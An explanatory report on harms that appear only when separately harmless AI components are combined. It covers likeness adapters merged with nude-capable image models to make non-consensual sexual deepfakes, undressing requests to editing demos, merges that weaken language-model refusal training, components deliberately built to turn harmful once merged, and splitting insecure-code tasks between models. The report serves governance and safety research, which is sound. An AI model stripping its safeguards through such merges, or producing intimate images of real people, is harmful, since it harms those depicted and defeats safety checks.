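# Governing harms that arise only when harmless AI model components are combined

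## Base models, adapters and embeddings, and why checking each one is not enough

Combination harms in AI are harms that no single published file causes but that appear when someone puts several files together. They arise because people often share AI models in pieces. A company publishes a large general model, thousands of hobbyists, firms and researchers publish small files that alter it, and anyone with a suitable computer can download a selection and assemble a model that none of the publishers has run. Most of these combined models are harmless, such as one that draws in a particular style or one that answers medical questions better. Some produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or answer dangerous questions that the original model would have refused. Checking each file separately can miss these results, so lawmakers and websites have to decide which file, person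 or moment a rule should apply to.

### The files

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and a program uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A component is any set of learned numbers that is distributed separately. The three kinds that matter here are base models, adapters and embeddings.

A base model is a trained model that runs on its own and to which people add other components. Common examples are Llama, Meta's family of language models, and Stable Diffusion, a family of image models.

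An adapter is a small file of weight changes that teaches a base model a subject, a style or a skill. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *LoRA* (2021). The method freezes the base model and trains only a few small tables of numbers beside it. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, a full copy took 350 gigabytes and an adapter 35 megabytes. One base model with a hundred adapters therefore needed about 354 gigabytes of storage, while a hundred full copies would have needed 35 terabytes. Image adapters also need little training material. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) reports that as few as 10 to 20 pictures can be enough. A likeness adapter makes an image model reproduce a real person's appearance.

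An embedding, in the sense used here, is smaller still. Image models turn each word of a written request into a vector, a row of numbers, before drawing anything. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) showed that three to five pictures of an object or style are enough to learn a vector for an invented word. The user installs the vector and includes the word in a request, and the model draws the object or uses the style without any change to its weights. Such a file takes about 30 kilobytes, according to *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023), compared with more than 5 gigabytes for a fully retrained image model.

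On the sites where hobbyists trade image components, adapters outnumber complete models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 items published between November 2022 and January 2025 on Civitai, the best-known of these sites. About 94% were adapters, which need a compatible base model, and about 4% were models that run on their own.

### How the files combine

Merging means adding or averaging the weights of several components to make one model. For LoRA adapters the sum is

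W = W₀ + Σ (sᵢ × Bᵢ × Aᵢ)

W₀ is one table of weights in the base model. A model has many such tables, and the same sum applies to each one that the adapters alter. Bᵢ and Aᵢ are the two small tables stored in adapter number i. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and multiplying them gives a table the same size as W₀, so the two can be added cell by cell. A square table with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a B and an A that are each four cells across on their narrow side hold 98,304 in total. The scale sᵢ sets how strongly the adapter acts. The adapter's maker stores a default, and the person who merges can raise it, lower it, set it to zero, or make it negative, which subtracts the adapter's changes. Σ means "add these up for all the adapters", and W is the table in the finished model.

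W has the same size and format as W₀, so a merged model looks like any other complete model. Someone who still has the adapter can subtract it to recover W₀. Someone who has only W cannot tell which base model and adapter were added to produce it, just as the number 7 could be the sum of 3 and 4 or of 5 and 2. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which proposes a method for folding several adapters into one, warns that merging makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour back to the original providers.

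Averaging combines complete models by setting each weight to the mean of the weights in the same position. Song and Zheng of Tencent explain in their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) why the models need a common base. Each weight keeps roughly the same function in models retrained from the same base, but positions don't correspond across models trained separately, so averaging those usually produces a useless model. Adapters also depend on their base, and public adapter files are often unreliable about which base that is. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), Aharon, Glazer and Aharon sampled 80 public adapters and found that only 6 passed two basic checks. The adapter's declared base had to match the intended one exactly, and the adapter had to change the weights by more than a negligible amount. Most failures were mismatched bases.

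The formula does not include embeddings. A user combines two embeddings by writing their invented words in one request, for instance to ask for a drawing of one learned subject in the style of another.

### Who handles them

The developer trains the base model and decides whether to publish its weights. The adapter maker trains an add-on for it, often with no connection to the developer. A hosting site stores the files and lets others find and download them. Hugging Face is the largest such site for models in general. The person who merges picks the components, sets their scales, and either runs the result privately or uploads it as a new model. The end user types the request and receives the output. One person may fill several of these roles. For example, an adapter maker who merges at home for private use is also the merger and the end user.

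Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that organisations that compress, retrain and repackage other people's base models, or build artistic adapters for them, now form a distinct layer in the middle of this chain. The records that link the layers are uneven. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used tags that name a model's parent to map 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees, but a third of the models had no model card, the page where a publisher describes a model's intended use and risks.

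Knowledge is spread just as unevenly. The developer cannot know which adapters will exist next year. The adapter maker does not learn what else people load with the adapter. The hosting site's operators have the files but cannot see how people combine them on private computers. Whoever merges the components knows what they are, but usually not how they interact. An end user may know only the finished model's name.

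### Why two safe components can make an unsafe model

Suppose a site accepts any model that answers fewer than 5% of harmful requests. A base model answers 1%, and two adapters each raise that to 4% when added alone, so both pass. If their effects simply add up, the model merged with both answers 7% and fails. Passing separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the combination will pass, even when the effects only add up, because each adapter is tested against the full four-point margin between the base model's rate and the limit.

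The formula adds weights, but the effects do not add up so neatly, because a model sends its calculations through many layers with non-linear steps between them. What one change does depends on the other changes present. Aharon and colleagues merged four adapters that had passed their checks into a Llama model. At full strength, the merge cut the model's score on a programming test from 62.8% to 44.5% but barely changed its score on a set of competition mathematics problems. With the same four adapters at half strength, the programming score was 56.1%. Knowing which adapters went into a merge is therefore not enough to predict how the merged model will behave. Song and Zheng describe a complete framework for predicting which abilities survive a merge as still out of reach, so anyone who wants to know has to make the merge and test it.

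The point can also be proved logically. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, treats an AI system as a set of abilities plus rules stating that whoever has certain abilities also gains another. If one agent (a program that acts with some independence) has ability u₁, another has u₂, and a rule states that u₁ and u₂ together yield a forbidden ability f, then the two agents can reach f together, though neither can alone. This example is enough for the proof, and Spera acknowledges that logicians have long known the pattern. Spera also has a provisional patent on related checking methods. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, likewise conclude that agents that are provably safe separately can behave unsafely as a group.

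Both works concern agents and tools, so they support the argument about weights only by analogy. In Spera's framework, anyone with the full list of rules can quickly compute everything a combination can reach. This encouraging result does not apply to weights, because nobody has such a list for a pair of adapters.

### Routes to a harmful combination

In the missing-ingredient route, each component supplies something the other lacks. A likeness adapter contributes a face, another component contributes nudity, and together they make sexual deepfakes. Both files work as described. This is almost exactly Spera's pattern, and producing the harm takes neither bad luck nor skill.

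Components can also weaken each other's safety without anyone intending or suspecting it. Language models learn to decline harmful requests through refusal training, but this behavior depends on the same weights as their other abilities, so a merge made to add a harmless skill can disturb it. How often this happens depends heavily on the base model. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Meet Safety* that adding a mathematics skill made a weakly trained base model answer more harmful requests, but not two strongly trained ones.

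In the remaining route, an attacker deliberately builds components that become harmful only when combined, and relies on someone unaware of this to merge them. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in the laboratory with pairs of language models that refused most harmful requests separately but complied with most of them once merged.

A rule that works for one of these routes may not work for another. Someone intends the harm in the deliberate route, but no one does in the accidental one. In the missing-ingredient route, the person who combines the files usually intends it, and the people who made them may be blameless.

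A person can also combine two models without merging them, by passing work from one to the other. In an early demonstration, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, 2024) split the writing of deliberately insecure software between a capable model, which did the innocent part, and a weaker model that refused fewer requests, which did the rest. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of attempts, while each alone succeeded in about 3% or less. The gain was smaller when the weaker model was already fairly capable. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of attempts alone and 50% with Opus. Another AI model graded the results, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the gap is wide. Inspecting the models' weights would not have revealed the problem, because it arose from passing work between them.

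### Counting the combinations

The obvious remedy is to test combinations as well as individual files, but the number of tests rises steeply with the number of files combined. Ten thousand adapters for one base model form 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion triples. Ten thousand is a modest number, since *Adapters as Data* (2026) draws on a research collection of 64,974 adapters for a single image model, all of them for synthetic faces. At one minute per test, one machine would need about 95 years for the pairs and some 317,000 years for the triples. A thousand machines would finish the pairs in five weeks and the triples in about three centuries.

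Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes each adapter is used at only one strength. If each can be used at five strengths, every pair needs 25 tests. Testing also has to continue as people upload new adapters. The 10,001st adapter forms 10,000 new pairs, which take a week to test.

Very few of these combinations are used, however. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 days of records from a commercial image service of the Chinese company Alibaba in late 2024. Only 1,090 of the 68,195 records (1.6%) involved more than one adapter. The 274 adapters that appeared at least ten times could form 37,401 pairs, but only 68 of those pairs recurred. In 85.8% of the requests with several adapters, every pair was a recurring one. Testing the 68 pairs for a minute each would take a little over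 an hour, though a minute is only enough for about one request, since requests with two adapters took 40 seconds on average. Downloads are similarly concentrated. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models made up 49.6% of all downloads from Hugging Face.

Testing the popular combinations first takes little work and covers much of what people do, but it covers less of what regulators worry about. Alibaba could see which adapters its customers loaded together because the work ran on its own machines, whereas a site that only offers downloads has no such record. Harmful combinations may also be rare, and a person who wants one has good reason to assemble it on their own computer.

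### What "benign" can mean

People who call a component benign may mean that its maker intended no harm, that it appeared harmless when tested without any other add-on, or that it causes no harm as people actually use it, including in combination with other components.

A component can easily be harmless in its purpose, its test results or its ordinary use without being harmless in all three. An actor might publish a likeness adapter so that fans can make film posters. The purpose is harmless, and so is every test image if the base model draws only clothed people. But if most people who download the adapter combine it with a pornographic one, it is not harmless in ordinary use. A team that moderates a forum might train an adapter to write abusive messages so that it can test its own filter. That adapter would immediately fail any test, but its purpose is protective, and so is its use if it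 stays within the team. Conversely, Li and colleagues designed their components to do harm, yet the individual models looked acceptable on a test of refusals.

The result of testing a component "alone" can also depend on the base model and the test used. An adapter cannot run without a base model, so every test of an adapter is a test of a combination, and the result holds for that base. This matters little for most adapters. Zhang and colleagues found that 79% of the adapters in the Alibaba records appeared with only one base model, though five appeared with 18 or more. The choice of test matters too, as Ma and colleagues found merged models that looked equally safe when tested with a fixed list of harmful requests but differed sharply under more determined attempts. Aharon and colleagues point out that their audit will pass a file that carries harmful behaviour, because it checks only whether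 an adapter fits its base and does anything at all.

### The comparison with export control

Export control laws require a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country. They are a useful comparison because they have dealt for decades with parts that are harmless separately. A pump, a valve or an industrial chemical may have hundreds of peaceful uses and still complete a weapon. Governments have responded with licences triggered by the intended use, thresholds for how large or concentrated a part must be before a rule applies, and duties that depend on what the supplier knows. All of these methods take into account what someone will make with an item, as well as the item itself. But they were developed for physical goods. A pump crosses a border once, with a seller, a buyer and an address on record, and stays in one plant until it wears out. The publisher of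 a model file still has it after every download, the people who download it may be anonymous, and the file can be used in any number of combinations at once. Refusing a second shipment of pumps still keeps those pumps out of a factory, but withdrawing an adapter a week after publication does not remove the copies people already have.

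## How image model components combine into tools for sexual deepfakes

The best-documented harm from combining components is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without their consent. People made such images with photo-editing software long before AI, but image models made the work faster and removed the need for most of the skill.

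### A face from one file, a body from another

Suppose a fan trains a likeness adapter on twenty ordinary photographs of an actor, taken at premieres and interviews. The adapter produces pictures of the actor in clothes when used with a base model that draws only clothed people. Someone else publishes a base model that can draw nude figures who resemble nobody in particular, which is lawful in many countries. A third person loads the adapter into this second model and asks for a nude picture of the actor. The base model has learned to draw nude bodies, the adapter changes its weights so that it draws the actor's face, and the combined model puts the two in a single image. Neither publisher ever had a sexual picture of the actor, and none had to exist before this one was made.

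Combining image model components into tools for sexual deepfakes is the simplest case of the missing-ingredient route. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* that a deepfake of a politician may be harmless satire, and that a deepfake becomes abusive through what it is combined with. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a similar division of work for video, with a supply chain of tens of developers, thousands of people who modify their models and millions of users.

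Some popular image models produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinić prompted the ten most downloaded complete models on Civitai with the single word "woman" and then "man", using identical settings. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The researchers used only one random starting point per model, so the test illustrates a tendency but doesn't measure its size. Still, someone who adds a likeness adapter to one of these models may get a nude image without looking for a second add-on.

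A model can produce adult content without advertising it. Wei and colleagues studied 2.7 million images posted on Civitai up to December 2023 and found that 37% of the adult images came from models without an adult label, whose users had asked for such content. A hosting site therefore cannot find every source of nudity by searching for files that mention it. The figure does not measure abuse, because many of those images show invented people.

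### Counting the likeness adapters

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) give the most detailed count in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They used the metadata that hosting sites publish with each file (names, tags, descriptions, upload dates and download counts). They generated no images, to avoid adding to the harm they were studying.

Researchers collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "celebrity". About 80% were LoRA adapters, and people had downloaded the models 14.9 million times since November 2022. Uploads were still accelerating, with almost 2,400 new models in December 2024. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

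Hawkins and colleagues then took 15,349 variants of two popular families of image model, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, and read their names and descriptions by hand. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. The 96% figure applies only to this smaller set, which leaves out rarely downloaded models. In the larger set, 97 of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models depicted a woman.

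According to model descriptions and online guides, making an adapter takes only about 20 photographs, 15 minutes of training and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a powerful home computer can have. One of the guides is a video that advertises the 15-minute training time, so these figures are better evidence of what newcomers are told than of what a typical adapter requires.

Wagner and Cetinić reached nearly the same total using a different label. They found 33,804 adapters that Civitai had marked as depicting a "person of interest", 15% of all adapters on the site. After discarding files whose subject was uncertain, they identified 8,243 different people. Both counts exclude unlabelled adapters and those that people kept private.

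Metadata can show how many files existed, whom they depicted and how often people downloaded them, but not what anyone made with them. One download may produce thousands of images or none, and a person may download the same file twice. The images on Civitai don't establish what people made either. Wagner and Cetinić found that the share rated unsuitable for work rose from 41% to 80% between January 2023 and December 2024, but that category appears to include revealing clothes, and many of the people in the images are invented. The site already prohibited explicit images of real people, so anyone making them had reason to post them elsewhere.

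More direct evidence comes from *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 on an anonymous forum where people exchange such images. Users mentioned adapters most often (13,834 times), followed by base models (10,009), while ready-made undressing products had 284 mentions. These counts don't measure how many images were made with each resource, and the forum attracts technically skilled people who are likelier than most to assemble their own tools. Still, its users openly want sexual images of real individuals, and they discuss adapters and base models more than any other resource.

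Many likeness models have also moved from Civitai to Hugging Face since Hawkins and colleagues counted them. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that Civitai banned paid requests for real people's likenesses in August 2024 and extended the stricter policy to the whole site in May 2025. Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 likeness models there in December 2024, in a narrower search.

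### How many were openly sexual

Unlike the actor's fan in the example above, some uploaders are not blameless. Many likeness adapters had tags, names or descriptions that pointed to sexual use, so their danger was visible before anyone combined them with other components. The available counts allow a rough estimate of how common this was. The second, third and fourth rows of the table are calculations from figures that Hawkins and colleagues published.

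| Group | Sign of sexual use | Share with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity models on Civitai (Hawkins and colleagues) | The tag "sexy" | 14.5% |
| The same models | Any of six sexual tags, if no model had more than one | About 24% |
| Popular likeness models on both sites (Hawkins and colleagues) | A sexual term in the name, or a subject who appears in pornography | About 12% |
| Downloads of the 100 most popular celebrity models (Hawkins and colleagues) | A subject who appears in pornography | About 13% |
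| Paid requests on Civitai for a real person's likeness (Ghosh and colleagues) | An adult sample image | 7% |

By file count, between an eighth and a quarter of likeness components were openly sexual, and the rest looked ordinary on the page.

Both parts of that split contain mistakes. "Sexy" may only describe a glamorous photograph. The second most common tag, "pornstar", describes the subject's occupation, which is a reason to suspect sexual use but not evidence that the person agreed to it. Some descriptions mention pornography only to discourage it.

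There are stronger reasons to think the labels understate sexual purposes. Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual depictions of real people, but the site tolerated files that could produce them as long as the sample images were not sexual. Uploaders therefore had good reason not to state a sexual purpose. Among paid requests, Ghosh and colleagues found 323 for a real person's likeness and classed 24 as adult, but the classification relied on the sample images, so a request with a clothed photograph and a sexual purpose could count as safe for work.

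A few files needed no second ingredient. One uploader stated that the adapter's training pictures were themselves adult, so that file supplied both the face and the nudity. Evidence of adult training pictures can also come from the file itself, because some adapters store the captions from their training. Wagner and Cetinić could read captions in part of a set of 40,000 popular files, and about half of those contained at least one sexual term. But that set covers adapters of every kind, and automatic captioning tools wrote many of the terms, so a caption is weak evidence of what the adapter's maker wanted.

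Nobody has matched the labels on likeness adapters to the images people made with them, so the share of abuse that comes from ordinary-looking adapters is unknown. Hypothetical figures give a sense of the range. If a quarter of adapters are openly sexual and people abuse all adapters equally often, the ordinary-looking ones account for three quarters of the abuse. If people abuse the openly sexual ones three times as often, the ordinary-looking ones still account for half. If only an eighth are openly sexual and people abuse those three times as often, the ordinary-looking ones account for 70%.

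The premise that the components are benign is partly wrong. A host could identify a substantial minority of these files by reading their pages, without considering how they combine with other components. But removing the labelled files would leave at least half of the problem in place, unless people overwhelmingly prefer those files.

### When one photograph is enough

An image model that accepts only text cannot draw a person it has never learned, so someone has to train it on that person's face. Image-editing models remove that step. The user uploads a photograph with a written instruction, and the model returns an altered version. Because the photograph supplies the likeness, nobody trains or publishes a file for that person.

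*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces sexual deepfakes from 2017, when Reddit users applied a face-swapping model to dozens of celebrity pictures, to December 2025, when X users made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with the chatbot Grok. A single picture of a person is now enough to make a deepfake within minutes.

*Unmoderated by Design*, an investigation by the European non-profit AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), measured how readily such tools are available through Spaces, the demos on Hugging Face that let anyone run a model in a web browser. The investigators tested nine models behind the site's top-ranked image-editing demos, and seven complied when given an AI-generated picture of a person and a single, undisguised request to remove clothing.

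The researchers also collected up to 100 of the most-liked demos in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these demos checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. The code shows only the safeguards that a demo's author added, and a model could in principle refuse on its own, so the result for the nine models matters.

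Finally, they set up their own image-editing demos, recorded one week of requests, and returned an error message to each. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual. Of these, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, or about three in five of all requests. Women were the targets in 95% of these cases. About 53 requests, or 6.7% of the sexual ones, concerned a minor. Two days after the report appeared, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask how it reviewed such demos before they became public.

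The 73% figure comes from an AI model's classification of the requests, and the researchers checked only a subset by hand. Some people who received an error may have reworded their request and tried again, and each attempt would count separately. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the figure as a lower bound for demos of this kind, because they did not advertise theirs as undressing tools. But it may not be one, since a new demo could attract an unusually large share of people whom other services have turned away. For the same reason, the figure is weak evidence about Hugging Face's users in general. Even if the true share were half as large, sexual requests would still be a main use of these demos.

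The victims also seem to differ. The popular likeness adapters mostly depict actors and musicians, whereas only 3.6% of the requests to the demos involved recognisable people. Part of this difference arises because the researchers looked at public sites, where an adapter of a classmate or colleague is less likely to appear. But famous people are also the easiest subjects for an adapter because there are hundreds of photographs of them to train on, while an editing model needs only one photograph of its subject.

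None of the people who typed those 1,081 requests needed a likeness adapter, so a law or site policy aimed at such adapters could work perfectly without preventing requests like these. It would still be useful, because as recently as November 2025 adapters were the most discussed resource on the forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied. But it would address only part of the harm, probably the part that falls on people who are already well known.

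A related difficulty for a rule about combinations is that the person making the deepfake may not combine any components. Sometimes the editing model was already a merge of a base model and an adult adapter before anyone put it behind a web page. In other cases the base model can produce the image without an adapter, using only a photograph, which is not a component and which no hosting site could inspect in advance. Both routes require a model or service that will put a particular person into a sexual image, and someone who asks it to. The ban on undressing apps that the European Parliament approved in June 2026 is aimed at that stage.

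## What merging does to the safety training of language models

Sexual deepfakes draw on what each component supplies, whereas the main worry with language models is that merging removes their refusal training. Researchers have measured this loss mostly on small open models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and the results depend heavily on which files they merged.

### How a merge can weaken refusals

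Refusal training changes a model's weights. Developers first produce a pretrained model, which continues text but has not been trained to decline requests. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, which produces a chat model. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) represents this second stage as the chat model's weights minus the pretrained model's. The difference also includes everything else the second stage taught, so it is only a rough record of refusal training.

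Call the pretrained weights P and the second-stage change R, so that the chat model is P + R. Suppose someone averages it with a specialist, P + T, that grew from the same pretrained model without refusal training. The result is

P + R/2 + T/2

and the merged model keeps only half of the change that taught it to refuse. Averaging two specialists that both started from the chat model gives P + R + (T₁ + T₂)/2, which leaves R whole.

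Adding a component to the chat model also leaves R whole, but the component's own changes may cancel part of it. If refusal training raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.60, a component that lowers the same weight by 0.08 leaves it at 0.52, close to its original value. Some components are designed to do this, such as the "uncensored" versions of chat models that hobbyists alter to stop refusing and then publish.

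Merging can also remove refusals in ways other than cancellation. Ma and colleagues estimated the direction of weight change that carries refusals in Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, and measured how much of each component's change lay along it. The share was about 0.1% for a mathematics adapter. It was 99% for an uncensored model, partly because the researchers had found the direction using a model made by the same recipe. A second uncensored model, made by a different recipe, had a share of only 0.1%, but merging it still raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 20% to 47%.

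Even training on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a model that at first answered none of the harmful requests in a test, but answered 83% of them after further training on harmless examples. Avoiding the examples that conflicted most with the safety training reduced the figure only to 54%.

Whether refusals survive a merge also depends partly on how large the safety training's changes to the weights are relative to the other model's. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Google Gemma model to refuse harmful requests and another to grade how harmful a request is. Training moved the refusing copy's weights four to five times as far in each layer as the grading copy's. Merges that weighted the two copies equally still refused 81–85% of harmful requests,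 compared with 88% for the refusing copy, but the share of requests they graded correctly fell from 77% to 13% at most. The researchers then retrained the refusing copy on less data, which shrank its changes. With one merging method, the new merge refused only 29% of harmful requests and recovered some of the grading ability, at 20%. This is a single case on a very small model, but it shows that a change's effect need not shrink in proportion to its size.

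### What happens when people add a skill

The broadest test is the August 2026 benchmark by Ma and colleagues. They merged each of three chat models separately with a mathematics adapter and with an uncensored model, using four merging methods at five strengths, for a total of 120 merged models. Each merged model received 400 harmful requests from a fixed list, and a response counted as harmful only if two AI graders agreed. The table gives the share of harmful responses, with the lowest and highest results across methods and strengths.

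| Chat model | Before merging | With the mathematics adapter | With the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 8.3–18.0% | 24.2–61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 6.0–8.3% | 17.7–55.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 50.0–66.5% | 50.7–65.2% |

The apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama with the mathematics adapter comes mostly from how responses to requests for copyrighted text were scored, so it does not mean that arithmetic makes models safer. Mistral, which already answered almost half of the requests, became worse with either component. The merging method made little difference.

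The uncensored results are less of a problem for file-by-file inspection than they look, because the danger was already visible in one component. Adding the whole difference between an uncensored model and the chat model reproduces the uncensored model, which would fail the same test without any merge. Merging at lower strength diluted the danger, and at a fifth of full strength Qwen's rate was about 27%. Testing the mathematics adapter on Mistral before publishing it would also have revealed Mistral's decline.

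Other measurements of mathematics adapters are less reassuring. Djuhera and colleagues trained adapters on school mathematics and on medical questions for four chat models, and the rate of harmful responses rose in all eight cases, by 6 to 23 percentage points. The mathematics adapter raised the rate from 11.3% to 28.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that showed no loss of safety in the benchmark. The two teams used different adapters, requests and grading rules. Djuhera and colleagues relied mainly on one AI grader, from a family that Ma and colleagues found too quick to label responses harmful. But a second grader showed similar trends, and a strict grader would normally inflate the scores both before and after training. The results more likely differ because "a mathematics adapter" is too broad a description to predict how a particular adapter will affect refusals.

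Two models with refusal training can be merged without becoming much less safe. Li and colleagues merged three ordinary pairs for comparison with their own experiment. The Llama 2 models answered 3.1% and 8.1% of harmful requests before merging and 1.9% after. The Llama 3 pair went from 1.0% and 1.9% to 3.1%, and the Mistral pair stayed at about 24%. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they are evidence against the idea that merging inevitably erodes safety.

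Ma and colleagues also merged a mathematics adapter into Gemma-2-9B. The merged model gave harmful answers to only 2% of the requests on the fixed list, but to 60% of a sample that the researchers reworded using publicly known tricks. Gemma had scored 64% on the reworded requests before the merge, so the weakness predated it. Attributing a bad result to a merge therefore requires the original model's score on the same test.

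### Mixing the pretrained model back in

People have good reasons to mix a chat model's weights with those of the pretrained model it was built from. Instruction training tends to make models overconfident, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that mixing in the pretrained weights partly corrects this. An equal mix of the two versions of Gemma-3-12B also scored 44.1% on a hard knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for the chat model and 42.4% for the pretrained model.

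They then used two scores to check how the mixing affected safety. ToxiGen concerns hateful language, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and a lower score is safer.

| Weight given to the chat model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
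| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0 (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Most of the toxicity protection disappeared at the first step. With a tenth of the weight on the pretrained model, Gemma lost 28 points and Qwen lost 25. Hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat, which makes sense because a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, and refusal training mainly affects whether the model reveals it.

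Neither test asks a model to carry out a harmful request, so the sweep is only indirect evidence about refusals. Gemma's ToxiGen score is identical for the pretrained model and the first three mixtures, which suggests the test cannot detect differences at that level. Still, the steep drop near the chat model is hard to dismiss because it appears in both model families.

### Merging as a repair

Averaging can also restore safety if the other model's refusal training is intact. A specialist trained from a chat model has weights P + R + T, where P is the pretrained weights, R is the change from refusal training, and T is the change from specialist training. T may include damage to refusals. Averaging the specialist with the original chat model, P + R, gives P + R + T/2, which keeps all of R and halves T.

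Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, merged models fine-tuned for reasoning, medicine, programming and tool use with the original models. The largest effect was in medicine. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to none of the 520 requests in one test. Training on conversations between patients and doctors raised the rate to 30%, and averaging with the original model cut it to 0.3% without lowering the medical score. On a second, more varied test, averaging cut the rate from 39% to 4%, still above the original model's 1.2%, while two more elaborate merging methods left it at 23–24%. Farn and colleagues tested only direct requests, so the merged model might still give harmful answers when users try harder to get them.

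Djuhera and colleagues repaired the specialist more selectively, merging a safety-trained adapter into only the layers that had deviated from the direction of refusal training. This cut the Llama-3.1 mathematics model's share of harmful responses from 28.3% to 8.8%, below the original chat model's 11.3%, with no loss in mathematical performance.

Ma and colleagues credit a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues with showing that careless merging degrades safety. Researchers then developed methods for preventing or reversing the damage, and Song and Zheng now list safety among the ordinary uses of merging. A rule that treated every merge as a warning sign would therefore also discourage people from using merging to repair a model's safety.

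### The "safety floor" argument

Hu and colleagues argue that publishing a diluted model creates no new risk for the community if the pretrained model is already public, since anyone who wants a model without refusal training can download that one. They call the pretrained model the "safety floor" and argue that any mix of it with the chat model is at least as safe.

The paper's figures do not quite support this argument. All nine Qwen mixtures scored below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and 15 of the 18 mixtures across both families scored above both parents on hazardous knowledge, by at most 2.4 points. These gaps are small and may be noise. More seriously, the argument assumes that a mixture's behaviour must lie between that of its parents, but the paper's main finding is that mixtures can outperform both parents on exam questions. Nothing in the method rules out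 the same result on harmful tasks.

The pretrained model may not refuse harmful requests, but it follows instructions badly, which makes it a poor choice for a misuser. In one test, Gemma's pretrained version followed 19% of the instructions, while the mixture that was nine tenths chat model followed 76%. A mixture that follows instructions well but refuses less often than the chat model could be more useful to a misuser than either of its parent models.

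Still, the conclusion mostly holds for someone who misuses a model knowingly, but for a different reason. Ma and colleagues examined six public versions of Qwen2.5-7B that their makers had altered to remove refusals, and five of them answered between 42% and 68% of harmful requests. Someone who wants an obedient, unguarded Qwen does not have to merge anything. This argument does not apply where a developer has published only the chat model and nobody has yet released an uncensored version.

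It also doesn't apply to a person who doesn't know that the model is weaker. A school might build a homework helper from a merged Gemma because its answers are rated higher. Otherwise it would have used the chat model, so the merge should be compared with that, and the public availability of the pretrained model is irrelevant to the school's pupils. The school might not notice the change, because when the merge was nine tenths chat model, Gemma lost 28 points on ToxiGen but followed instructions almost as well as before (76.2% against 77.1%).

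A merged model can also be more dangerous than its base model if the merge adds a skill the base model lacked. Suppose a specialist model has learned a dangerous subject but still refuses to misuse it, and someone merges it with a model that refuses nothing. The merged model may have the specialist's knowledge and the other model's compliance. Comparing it with the original pretrained model would miss the added knowledge.

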